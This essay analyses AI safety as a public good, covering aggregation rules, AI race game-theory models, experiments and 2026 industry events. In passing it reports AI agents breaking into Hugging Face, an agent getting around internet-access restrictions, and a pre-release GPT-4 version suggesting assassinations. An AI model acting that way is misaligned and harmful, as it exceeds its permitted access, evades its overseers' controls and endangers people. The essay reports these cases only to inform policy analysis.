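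### Adding more people, and deciding who should pay

Varian applied Hirshleifer's rules to computer systems that many programmers and administrators keep running. In his model, each person weighs the cost of extra effort against how much it raises the chance that the system works. Under the sum and maximum rules, the person with the highest ratio of benefits to costs makes all the effort. Under the minimum rule, the person with the lowest ratio determines how reliable the system is.

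Suppose everyone values the system equally but some find the work harder than others. Adding people then improves reliability under the sum rule, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds the work easy. It reduces reliability under the minimum rule, because a larger group is also more likely to include someone who finds the work very hard. If AI safety follows the minimum rule, the arrival of new developers is a problem even when most of them are careful.

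The rule also affects which kind of liability works. Under the sum rule, Varian would fine whoever can prevent a failure most cheaply, and set the fine equal to everyone else's losses. This encourages that person to do the efficient amount of work, and nobody else needs to do any.

Under the minimum rule, everyone's effort is necessary. Strict liability generally fails because a person who expects full compensation for a failure has no reason to help prevent it. Varian shows that a negligence rule can work, because it gives each party a reason to meet the court's standard of care when the others do. This argument assumes that a court can identify the right standard, but it doesn't depend on whether companies can pay damages.

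### Barrett's five types

The economist Scott Barrett extended the classification to problems between countries. He kept Hirshleifer's three rules under different names and added mutual restraint, where countries must refrain from something, and coordination, where they must do the same thing. AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI, reprinted the table from his book on global public goods and applied it to AI.

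| Type | Examples | Is enforcement difficult? | Institutions that supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | Asteroid defence, knowledge, geoengineering | Not normally | Treaties in some cases, international organisations in others |
| Weakest link | Disease eradication, securing nuclear materials | Yes, unless countries only need to coordinate | World Health Assembly consensus, Security Council resolutions, customary law |
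| Aggregate effort | Limiting climate change, protecting the ozone layer | Yes | Treaties |
| Mutual restraint | Not using nuclear weapons, non-proliferation | Yes | Treaties, norms, customary law |
| Coordination | Standards for measuring time or building oil tankers | No, once enough countries take part | Non-binding resolutions, treaties in some cases |

The types also differ in whether countries need to share costs. Rich countries need to help poor ones with aggregate efforts, and sometimes with weakest-link goods. Barrett sees no need for countries to jointly fund restraint or coordination. A ban on nuclear tests, for example, saves countries the cost of testing, though someone still has to pay for monitoring.

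Single-best-effort goods in Barrett's classification can still be hard to supply. A review with the same title as his book, *Why Cooperate?*, gives the example of a navigation system that several countries could each profitably build alone. They may still build too little because each government would rather leave the cost to another country that can afford it. B and C are in the same position under the maximum rule, since each would happily use the other's wall.

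### Inventing a safety method and using it

AI Impacts used the table to divide AI safety into parts, for a future in which governments lead the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). It classified the technical problem of making such a system controllable and giving it suitable values as a single best effort, because one country could find the solution for everyone. If countries weren't racing each other, at least one would probably make a serious attempt, as with asteroid defence.

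The essay classifies the political problem as one of mutual restraint. A government that controlled superintelligence might try to keep the benefits for its own country, its political allies or some other group. Other governments would expect this and might race to build the system first, neglecting safety to save time. Every government capable of building superintelligence would have to hold back to prevent such a race.

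Blomquist and colleagues use three of Barrett's types, but not mutual restraint. They treat a breakthrough in formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, as a best-shot good, and recommend concentrating resources on such problems. They describe basic safety capabilities and monitoring as a weakest-link good, because unsafe development in one country can endanger the rest. Their example of aggregate effort is shared standards for assessing AI systems, which they compare with the rules that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals.

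The standards example is less clear than the other two. Blomquist and colleagues warn that developers could move to countries with lighter rules. If moving were easy, the country with the lightest rules would determine how safely the most reckless developers behaved, however strict other countries were. The standards would then be closer to a weakest-link good.

A single safety measure can also depend on the best effort when it is invented and on the weakest when it is adopted. Someone had to invent a polio vaccine only once, but eradicating polio requires health workers to vaccinate enough children in every country where the virus could spread. One laboratory could likewise discover how to control highly capable AI systems, but this would prevent a catastrophe only if the developers of all such systems used the method. Some might refuse if it made their systems slower or more expensive,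 so public funding for research can produce the method without getting every developer to use it.

### One reckless developer among careful ones

The risk-budget calculation helps show when the least careful developer decides the outcome. Suppose two developers each create a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe and a third creates a 20 per cent chance. If the risks are independent, the total is

1 − (0.999 × 0.999 × 0.8) ≈ 20.2 per cent.

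If both careful developers eliminated their risks entirely, the total would fall only to 20 per cent. If the reckless developer halved its risk, the total would fall to about 10.2 per cent. An extra dollar spent on safety is therefore likely to achieve much less at a careful developer than at the reckless one.

This resembles the minimum rule only because the risks are unequal. If ten developers each create a 1 per cent risk, none of them is the weakest link. Each can remove at most about a tenth of the total risk, so many of them must act to reduce it substantially.

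Independent risks follow a form of the sum rule in both cases. If developer *i* creates a risk *p*ᵢ, its contribution is −ln(1 − *p*ᵢ), where ln is the natural logarithm, and the contributions add up to −ln(1 − total risk). The two careful developers contribute about 0.001 each, while the reckless one contributes 0.223, which is nearly all of the total.

The reckless developer's precautions have a small additional advantage, because care is worth less when others are reckless. If that developer removes 0.1 percentage points of risk, the total falls by almost 0.1 points, but if a careful developer removes the same amount, the total falls by 0.08 points. In Arce and Sandler's terms, safety from independent accidents is a weaker-link good, though only mildly so when the risks are small.

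Misuse is often closer to a true weakest-link problem. Barrett puts securing nuclear materials in that category. A thief can choose the least guarded store, and a terrorist who wants help making a biological weapon can likewise choose whichever sufficiently capable AI model has the weakest safeguards. If five companies' models reliably refuse and a sixth's helps, further improvements to the first five's safeguards will do little to stop him.

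A regulator worried about accidents at many similar companies needs to improve standards across the industry. If the main concern is misuse, or one exceptionally reckless company, the regulator needs to find the least careful developer and make it improve. That developer can be hard to identify, since the company that reports the lowest risk may have looked least carefully for problems.

### When it pays to be the weakest link

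On Hirshleifer's island, someone who builds a low dike gets flooded along with everyone else and gains nothing from having a lower dike than his neighbours. An AI developer that skips safety tests can also expose everyone to a catastrophe, but it may release its product months before its competitors and take their customers. It therefore has a reason to be less careful than they are.

Brooks reproduces a game that economics textbooks use to explain weakest-link goods. Two players can each take a precaution that costs 1, and each receives a benefit of 2 if both take it. The first two rows of the table show one player's payoffs in that game. The last row adds a commercial lead, worth 2, for a developer that skips the precaution while its rival takes it.

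| One developer's choice | Payoff if the rival is careful | Payoff if the rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | −1 |
| Careless, with no lead to gain | 0 | 0 |
| Careless, with a lead worth 2 | 2 | 0 |

Without the lead, each developer wants to match the other. If its rival is careful, a developer gets 1 for being careful and 0 for being careless. If its rival is careless, it gets −1 for being careful and 0 for being careless. This is an assurance game, in which two developers who trust each other can both be careful.

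With the lead, each developer does better by being careless whatever its rival does. Both end up with 0, although they could have had 1 each. The precaution still protects them only if both take it, so the aggregation rule is the same as before. But the private reward for carelessness has turned the assurance game into a social dilemma. If *b* is the benefit of joint safety, *c* the cost of the precaution and *w* the value of the lead, this happens when

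*w* > *b* − *c*.

It is therefore misleading to infer from the weakest-link label that developers will want to match one another's precautions. That conclusion holds only if being less careful brings no large private advantage. When it does, the problem belongs with Barrett's mutual-restraint goods, even if one careless developer is enough to cause a disaster. (How much a developer fears a catastrophe itself affects the size of *b*, and models of AI races try to work out how far this fear can offset the rewards of winning.)

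The remedy also depends on which game developers are playing. In an assurance game, a developer may need only good evidence that its rivals are being careful. In a social dilemma, a developer with the same evidence would see a chance to get ahead by being less careful, so the parties need some way to punish carelessness or reduce the reward for it. They could agree, for example, that nobody may sell a system until an outside body has tested it, so that a company would gain no time by skipping its own tests.

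An AI Impacts essay treats the taboo on using nuclear weapons as a precedent for restraint. No country has used them in war since 1945, even when a nuclear power could have gained a military advantage over an enemy without them. The taboo was not inevitable, and grew partly out of a shared understanding of how terrible a nuclear war would be. The essay suggests that a similar understanding of superintelligence, supported by a treaty, could restrain the countries able to build it. It considers a world government a more complete solution, but doubts there will be one in time.

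The comparison is encouraging about norms but leaves out the serious difficulty of detecting violations. Everyone would know if a country used a nuclear weapon, whereas a developer can weaken its safety tests without outsiders noticing. Governments also agree on what a nuclear explosion does, but AI developers and officials still disagree about how dangerous AI systems are. Nuclear non-proliferation may be a closer comparison, since countries can build weapons in secret and others rely on inspections to detect them.

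### When well-meaning developers disagree

Mutual restraint can fail even if nobody is selfish. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the "unilateralist's curse". It arises when several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each judges independently whether it would be beneficial. The person who most overestimates its benefits is the most likely to act, so the action may go ahead even when nearly everyone else correctly thinks it harmful.

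Suppose *n* developers could each publish a dangerous AI model's weights, the numbers others need to run it. Publishing would do more harm than good, but each developer has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. If each developer publishes whenever it makes this mistake, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

| Number of developers | Chance that at least one publishes |
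|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

The chance of a mistake grows in this example, even though no developer is greedy or unusually careless, because the most favourable judgement decides what happens. This is the maximum rule applied to opinions. Publication is also hard to reverse, so the other developers can't easily correct the mistake.

Geoengineering, which Barrett lists as a single best effort, has the same feature. One country might be able to cool the planet without help, so there is less danger that nobody will act. But it could do so even if every other country had good reasons to object, which makes a harmful mistake harder to prevent.

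Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that people in this position give weight to the group's judgement, even when they privately disagree. They can share their evidence, follow a collective decision or act only if their own estimate is favourable enough to allow for the curse. If the five developers agreed to publish only when at least three favoured it, the chance of a harmful publication would fall from 41 per cent to about 0.9 per cent.

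That improvement depends on the mistakes being independent. If all five developers relied on the same flawed safety test, they would tend to make the same mistake, and a vote would help much less. A stricter rule could also block beneficial actions. If publishing a model would be beneficial, but all five developers had to agree and each independently had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly opposing it, there would be a 41 per cent chance that at least one blocked it. The choice of rule should therefore depend on which mistake would be worse, and there is a strong case for caution when one of them could be an irreversible catastrophe.

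## Whether developers' own stake in survival removes the conflict of interest

A developer that causes a global catastrophe will probably die in it, so some people conclude that AI development involves no tragedy of the commons. Nobody wants extinction, and nobody benefits from having their own project cause it instead of a competitor's. Hardin's herdsman could sell his extra animal and leave most of the damage to others, but a developer can't spend its profits if everyone is dead. On this view, companies move fast because they think the danger is small or the benefits are huge. More cautious people disagree with them about facts and values, but the companies aren't trapped into acting against their own interests.

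Developers have a strong selfish reason to avoid a catastrophe. Whether it is strong enough depends on what they gain by taking the risk and what they expect their rivals to do.

### One company's lives and everyone's

Economists estimate how much people value their own survival from evidence such as the extra pay they demand for dangerous work. A common American figure is $10 million per life, which means a typical person would pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of dying. In 2025 the economist Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI and concluded that spending at least 1 per cent of gross domestic product a year on reducing the risk could be worthwhile even if people cared nothing for future generations. For the United States, that is about $300 billion a year.

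So purely selfish people have a large stake in AI safety. But $300 billion is what Americans should be willing to spend together, and a selfish developer counts only the lives of its own people. Suppose a company's 5,000 employees each care only about themselves and three relatives. At $10 million per life, extinction would cost this group $200 billion. If releasing a system now would earn the company $20 billion, then on selfish grounds it should accept an extinction risk of up to 10 per cent.

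Now suppose the release is worth $2 trillion to the world, including the company's profit. Eight billion lives, at a cautious $1 million each, are worth $8,000 trillion, so the world should accept a risk of at most 0.025 per cent. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and halves with each year of testing, the company would release the system after about one year, but it would be better for the world if the company waited nearly ten.

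Defenders of the self-interest view reply that developers share in AI's benefits as well as its dangers, so their incentives already reflect much of what matters to society. But their incentives match society's only if they receive the same share of both. The company in this example gets 1 per cent of the benefits and bears 0.0025 per cent of the losses, so it tolerates 400 times as much risk as the world should. If its share of the benefits were smaller than its share of the losses, it would be too cautious. Governments can also be too cautious, for example when officials gain political credit for a trade restriction whose costs fall on people all over the world.

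Fear of death has not always kept powerful people from taking catastrophic risks. During the Cold War, governments repeatedly risked a nuclear war that their own leaders might not have survived.

Competition widens the gap between private and social interests. A company that expects a rival to release a dangerous system anyway will count only the risk that its own release adds, as in the interdependent security problem. Meanwhile, a slight lead may determine whether the company makes enormous profits or goes bankrupt.

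### Three games with the same catastrophe

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a LessWrong post by someone who teaches philosophy, argues that the AI race is often an assurance game, though many people describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, the two-player version of a social dilemma. In the post's model, two sides can each build superintelligence or pause. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. The winner then either controls its system and benefits at the loser's expense, or loses control and destroys everyone.

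In the table, winning has a payoff of 1 and a catastrophe has a payoff of −9. Losing to a rival that controls its system has a payoff of −1 in the first two rows and −0.5 in the third. If both sides pause, each gets 0.

| Chance of losing control | Build while the rival pauses | Pause while the rival builds | Both build | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.5 | −1.4 | −0.45 | Social dilemma |
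| 20% | −1.0 | −2.6 | −1.8 | Assurance game |
| 1%, with a smaller loss from losing | +0.90 | −0.59 | +0.16 | Both prefer to race |

At 5 per cent, each side wants to build regardless of what the other does, although both would be better off pausing. At 20 per cent, a side that expects its rival to pause also wants to pause, because the prize no longer makes up for the danger. In the last row, both sides would rather race than pause together, so they face no dilemma. The table leaves out people outside the race, who may still have a great deal to lose.

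If winning is worth *W* and a catastrophe costs *D*, the dilemma gives way to an assurance game when the chance of losing control exceeds

*W* / (*W* + *D*).

The threshold is 10 per cent when a catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent when it is 99 times as bad. It doesn't depend on how much a side would suffer by losing the race, although people who think an agreement is hopeless often stress how terrible it would be to fall behind.

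A developer may value winning much more than the post assumes. One reader pointed out that superintelligence could let someone who would otherwise die of old age live almost indefinitely. If winning were as good as a catastrophe is bad, the threshold would rise to 50 per cent. Each side also acts on its own estimate of the risk, so a government that puts it at 1 per cent will be tempted to build even if the true figure is 20 per cent.

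Even in the assurance game, each side wants to build if it expects the other to, but this assumes that only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. Suppose instead that both systems carry an independent 20 per cent risk and either could destroy everyone. If both sides build, the total risk is 36 per cent and each side's expected payoff is about −3.2. Pausing while the rival builds gives −2.6, so pausing is better whatever the rival does. The self-interest view is correct in this case, but it depends on the risk being high and growing with each additional system.

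*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues the opposite, that the race is a lasting prisoner's dilemma. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) Overfishing becomes less profitable as fish grow scarce, but a lead in AI doesn't run out. Countries cut emissions over decades and can see whether others are doing the same, whereas the winner in AI may take everything in a single round, and rivals can't see a company's safety failures. The essay also gives the strongest objection to its own argument, which is that if racing makes a developer more likely to lose control of its system, the prize is worth much less than it seems, and the dilemma starts to turn into an assurance game.

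### When only the winner's safety matters

In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published *Racing to the Precipice*, an early and influential model of an AI race. Each team has some level of capability and chooses how careful to be on a scale from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care finishes first. The chance that the winner's system is safe equals the winner's level of care, regardless of how careful the other teams are.

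Every team gets a payoff of 0 if there is a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *e* if a rival does, where *e* is the enmity between them. A team doesn't mind who wins safely if *e* = 0, but considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Suppose team A is 0.3 ahead of team B, and both know it. If A chooses care *s*, B can overtake it only by choosing slightly less than *s* − 0.3. B will do this if it prefers a riskier victory of its own to a safer one by A, that is, if

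*s* − 0.3 > (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* > 0.3/*e*.

A can therefore afford care of at most 0.3/*e* without losing the race.

| Enmity | A's level of care | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 or less | 1 | 0% |

Both teams give full weight to their own destruction in every row, yet this removes the danger only if the lead is at least as large as the enmity. If A's lead shrinks to 0.1 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. A developer that is far ahead, or that can accept a rival's success, has room to be careful. In the paper's model, extra teams can also increase the danger, as can better information about everyone's capabilities.

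### When the disaster cancels out

David Tan reaches a bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. He compares the developer that deploys AGI first with the one that comes second. Let *V* be the value of the prize, *π* the chance that the system is safe, *D* the cost of a disaster to each developer, *I* the cost of deployment and *S* the share of the prize that goes to the loser. The payoffs are

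- leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected cost of a disaster, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a developer compares leading with following. Suppose the prize is 100, the chance of safety is 50 per cent, deployment costs the leader 10, a disaster costs each developer 200 and the follower gets no prize. The leader's expected payoff is −60 and the follower's is −100, so leading is better by 40. If a disaster cost 2,000, the payoffs would be −960 and −1,000, and leading would still be better by 40.

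Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes for which developers deploy at an expected loss. In the example, a developer would rather lead than follow once the prize exceeds 20, but deploying brings an expected gain only above 220. When the loss from a disaster is 2,000, the upper limit rises to 2,020, so a worse disaster enlarges the region.

This result assumes that somebody will deploy the system now. Both developers could also wait, in which case each gets 0. If the rival would deploy with probability *ρ*, the expected loss from waiting is only *ρ* times the expected disaster. In the example, deploying first is the better choice only if *ρ* exceeds 60 per cent. With the larger disaster, it must exceed 96 per cent. A worse disaster therefore deters a developer that sees some chance that both will wait, and the cancellation is exact only when it sees none. Tan notes that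 an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon lets the players choose to cooperate before the race begins. In that model, a large enough danger turns the dilemma into a coordination game.

Fear of a disaster can even encourage racing. Suppose a developer thinks its own system has a 60 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 50 per cent. It then believes that deploying first lowers the chance of a disaster by 10 percentage points. That belief adds 20 to the value of leading if the loss from a disaster is 200, and 200 if the loss is 2,000. Tan calls this the saviour premium, and cites Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI as leaders who have justified competing in roughly this way, though they can't all be right that their own company is the safest.

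*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a reason to doubt such confidence. Tests that reveal when a system is too dangerous help only if the developer can then stop, and a race makes stopping harder. Racing also leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability. A company that expects to be safer than its rivals may lose that advantage by hurrying to beat them.

Sharing the prize weakens the incentive to hurry, however severe the disaster, because it reduces the reward for being first. In the first example, a loser's share of 40 per cent would make leading and following equally attractive.

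### How much rivalry adds to the danger

The number of competitors also affects how well self-preservation works. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more firms, the industry devotes more of them to speed, and the chance that AGI brings doom rises. In the model, firms expect to gain from AGI below a critical market size, but above it they race even though they expect to lose.

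Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose a firm gains 100 if it wins safely, every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe, and the firms are equally likely to win. With two firms and a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, each expects 45 − 10 = 35. With five firms and a 20 per cent risk, each expects 16 − 20 = −4, so all five would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if one firm left and the risk fell only to 17 per cent, it would expect −17 instead of −4. Dziuda explains in an article by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a firm that will suffer the catastrophe anyway may as well take part and hope to win.

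The model's policy implications are therefore more complicated than slowing every firm down. According to UChicago Harris, giving firms more resources may make development safer when there are only a few firms, because they can spend more on both safety and speed. A public project that put safety first could also make private firms more careful.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up developers. The model covers the period from when AI automates software engineering for AI to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies choose how much computing power to devote to making their systems more capable, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three hope to gain.

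| | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Each company chooses its own pace | 18 months | 75% |
| One rule sets the pace for all three | 69 months | 4.1% |

The common rule in the second row maximises the companies' joint payoff and ignores the harm to everyone else. In this scenario, companies that cared only about themselves would want to take almost four times as long if all of them did. The self-interest view therefore correctly describes the companies' joint incentive, but not the incentive of each company acting alone.

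Shared danger explains only a small part of why companies race. Discounting reduces the value of a company's stake by 0.25 per cent for each month of delay. Since the company counts only a third of the industry's danger, it should accept a month's delay if that would reduce the industry's cumulative hazard by more than 0.75 percentage points. At racing speed, an extra month would reduce it by 8.3 points, but the companies in the model still refuse because arriving earlier improves their chances of winning the commercial prize.

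Gan calls the calibration illustrative, and its main inputs, including the 18 months and the 75 per cent, come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also sets the companies' sensitivity to the contest so that they race at the assumed speed, which builds a strong contest into the model. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, removing the contest before the shared danger still closes 69 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. The average over the two orders of removal is 44 per cent.

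The two models differ in how much one cautious company can achieve. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, competitors also slow down if one company can credibly commit to moving more carefully. In Gan's calibration, rivals slow down only partially, so one company's restraint reduces the risk much less than a common rule would.

### When companies can respond to each other

In most of these models, developers choose once and can't react to what their rivals do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms speed up or slow down at any time. A safety threshold, which stands for progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a steady rate *g*, and the firms' top speed is 1. If the more capable firm goes beyond the threshold, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Each firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability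 and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's.

The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", a single number for how dangerous it is to race from the safety threshold. Its two cut-offs are (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, which equal 0.5 and 1 when *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1.

| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Either racing or keeping pace with safety |
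| Above 1 | Keeping pace with safety |

Below the lower cut-off, both firms earn more if they both race than if they both go slowly, even after accounting for the disaster. Between the cut-offs, both would rather go slowly together, but each will race if it expects the other to, much as in an assurance game. Above the upper cut-off, a firm at the safety threshold gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

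The model therefore supports the self-interest view when the danger is high enough. Faster progress on safety and more patient firms also make restraint easier. But the firms care only about lost profits, so when the danger is below the lower cut-off, they can all agree that racing is best even though it exposes the public to a risk it would never accept.

In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead slows until its rival catches up, but the rival keeps racing. The firm's payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. The loss is only about 1.5 per cent, but it is enough to make a self-interested firm race. If the rival is also willing to slow down, the same slowdown leads to lasting safety.

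Secrecy makes this kind of cooperation harder. If firms can see only the systems their rivals have deployed, a cheater can build a lead inside its laboratory before anyone responds. When the danger is moderate, restraint lasts only if the delay between development and deployment is short enough. Better information makes the race more dangerous in *Racing to the Precipice*, but teams in that model choose their level of care once, so learning that a rival is close only tempts them to cut corners. Firms that can respond later can also use information to detect and punish cheating.

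### Experiments with people and language models

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people played rival companies in a simple race. The analysis covers 338 participants recruited online. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, the game had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, and the players split the prize if they were level.

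A winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything. The probability was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The loser always kept all earlier earnings.

Even at the highest level of risk, the prize gave players a strong incentive to choose Unsafe. Two players who both chose Safe for nine rounds earned 59 units each. If one of them chose Unsafe just once, that player won the race and had an expected payoff of about 99 units, despite a 10 per cent risk of losing everything. Participants often chose Unsafe at every level of risk.

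The experiment supported neither of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent had no detectable effect on how often people chose Unsafe, and neither did their general willingness to take risks, as measured in a separate task. A later exploratory analysis found that people responded to their opponents' choices. For a player who was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were almost twice as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round.

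The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Being ahead was associated with fewer Unsafe choices after both players had chosen Safe, but the result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that these are associations, since each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the game.

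*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language model versions on the same game, with two to five players, and found no common strategy. Models with similar overall rates of Unsafe choices could respond very differently to their opponents, and adding competitors had no consistent effect. Some models could recite the rules but had trouble keeping track of the race or calculating payoffs. Their choices could also change when the researchers supplied correct arithmetic or altered the form of the answers, although the rules stayed the same. The results are therefore better evidence of the difficulty of using language models as test subjects than of how AI companies behave.

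In both experiments, the disaster destroys only the careless winner's payoff, so a player can avoid it completely by being careful or losing the race. In a global catastrophe, the careful loser dies too, so holding back offers much less protection. Players in the experiments therefore had a stronger private reason for caution than developers have in Tan's model, and they still took many risks. But they played for small sums of money, and the experiments can't show how anyone would behave if a mistake could kill both sides.

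### What AI companies did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. Similarly, in the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a large lead lets a developer be cautious without losing the race. The policy change is consistent with Anthropic facing either a social dilemma or an assurance game, because in both a company that expects its rivals to race has reason to race too.

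OpenAI did slow down on its own. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and, according to its own account in *Path to Astra*, held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September it paused more work on its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for October.

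These pauses are evidence against the idea that competition always prevents a company from stopping. They are weaker evidence that fear of a shared catastrophe restrains developers, because OpenAI also had ordinary reasons to stop. A company whose systems attack others may face lawsuits, investigations and a loss of customers, and it bears most of those costs itself. OpenAI's position was therefore more like that of a participant in the race experiments than that of a developer in a race towards extinction. The early pauses were also short, so they provide little evidence about whether OpenAI would give up a lead for years.

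Calls to slow down together are more informative. Defenders of the self-interest view once argued that if companies wanted everyone to slow down but felt unable to do so alone, they would lobby for limits on the whole industry. They saw no such lobbying at the time. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the American government to back an international effort to make this possible.

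If these leaders are sincere, they are not in a game where everyone prefers to race. Their statements fit both a social dilemma and an assurance game, since players in either would like everyone to hold back. Critics suspect that the leaders favor government intervention because it would protect established companies from new competitors. UChicago Harris reports a more ordinary explanation from the economists behind the critical-market-size model, that common rules relieve each firm of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

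On 29 September, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that it contains no penalties and no limit on speed, so each company still has as much to gain from going faster as it did before. A binding limit would better test their motives. Companies in an assurance game would keep to the limit without the threat of punishment, as long as they could check on one another.

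## What can be withheld and what gets used up

To check on one another, companies would need people who can test AI systems, computers to run the tests on, and methods that work. People use "AI safety" to mean all of these, as well as the absence of catastrophe. But these things differ in how easy they are to withhold and whether they run out.

Excludability is the harder of the two tests to apply because exclusion can mean keeping others from the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe, from knowledge about safety, or from creating the risk. A government could fail completely at one of these and do quite well at another.

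### The benefit of a catastrophe not happening

As the public-good argument assumes, nobody can exclude a country from humanity's survival. The only exception would be to create a second danger that threatened that country alone.

Companies also sell a narrower kind of safety, which they can easily withhold from customers who don't pay. For example, only the hospitals that pay for a more reliable AI system get fewer wrong diagnoses from it. The seller can charge for reliability, so it has a good reason to provide it.

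This difference matters to anyone deciding which research to fund. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) discusses alignment work, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. This work can reduce large-scale risks, but it also makes products more useful, so companies already have strong reasons to pay for it. Public money might replace money that companies would have spent anyway. The paper therefore advises governments and charities to favour work that reduces risk a lot relative to how much it improves products.

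### Safety knowledge as a secret or a club good

A company that learns how to stop AI systems from deceiving their users can share the method without using it up, or keep it secret. Blomquist and colleagues argue that intellectual property restricts this kind of knowledge only temporarily, and that the knowledge eventually influences the whole field, where researchers have usually shared papers and code openly. But commercial pressure could end the custom of open publication. Trade secrets also don't expire, so a company can keep a method to itself until its staff reveal it or someone else discovers it.

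Companies can also share knowledge within a group. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. In 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their systems. Because the members can withhold this information from outsiders, it is a club good.

An example with invented figures shows what a club can achieve. Suppose a safety method costs $60 million to develop. Each of six developers would save $25 million in accident and lawsuit costs by using it, and each developer that used it would reduce the public's expected losses by $100 million.

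| Who gets the method | Developers' total gain after costs | Public's gain | Would developers pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the developer that pays | −$35 million | $100 million | No |
| A club of four | $40 million | $400 million | Yes, at $15 million each |
| All six, free of charge | $90 million | $600 million | Not alone, and each would rather others paid |

The club works because it can exclude non-members. A developer that stays out saves $15 million but loses a method worth $25 million. If the members planned to publish the method, the developer could stay out and still get the $25 million benefit.

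Once the method exists, however, keeping it from the last two developers wastes $250 million in benefits, since giving them a copy costs almost nothing. Samuelson objected to tolls on uncrowded roads for the same reason. Excluding developers is worse than excluding drivers, because a developer without the method may cause a catastrophe that kills the club's members too.

### When safety research also makes systems more capable

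A company that pays for a safety method may want to keep it secret, because the same method would improve a rival's products. Blomquist and colleagues call this overlap between safety and capability the "safety-capability paradox". For example, research on what happens inside an AI model helps people supervise it, but may also help them build a more powerful one. Blomquist and colleagues say research on alignment and on supervising very capable systems has this overlap. Shutdown mechanisms, tools for detecting harmful content and procedures for responding to accidents are easier to separate from capability, so companies and governments have less to lose by sharing them.

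The training of GPT-4, which Guest and colleagues recount, shows that the same technique can make a model both more helpful and less harmful. OpenAI used people's preferences between the model's answers to guide its further training, first to make it as helpful as possible and then to make it less harmful. A tester using the version between these stages posed as an extremist who wanted to slow AI progress, and the model suggested assassinating leading people in the field and named them. OpenAI never intended to release that version, but a rival that learned the technique could have stopped after the first stage.

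Suppose that a self-interested company could lower a rival's chance of causing a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points by sharing a method. If the company's own people would lose the equivalent of $200 billion in a catastrophe, sharing is worth $200 million to them. But if the method would also improve the rival's product and cost the company $500 million in profits, the company will keep it to itself, even though sharing would be worth $10 billion to a world that would lose $10 trillion in a catastrophe.

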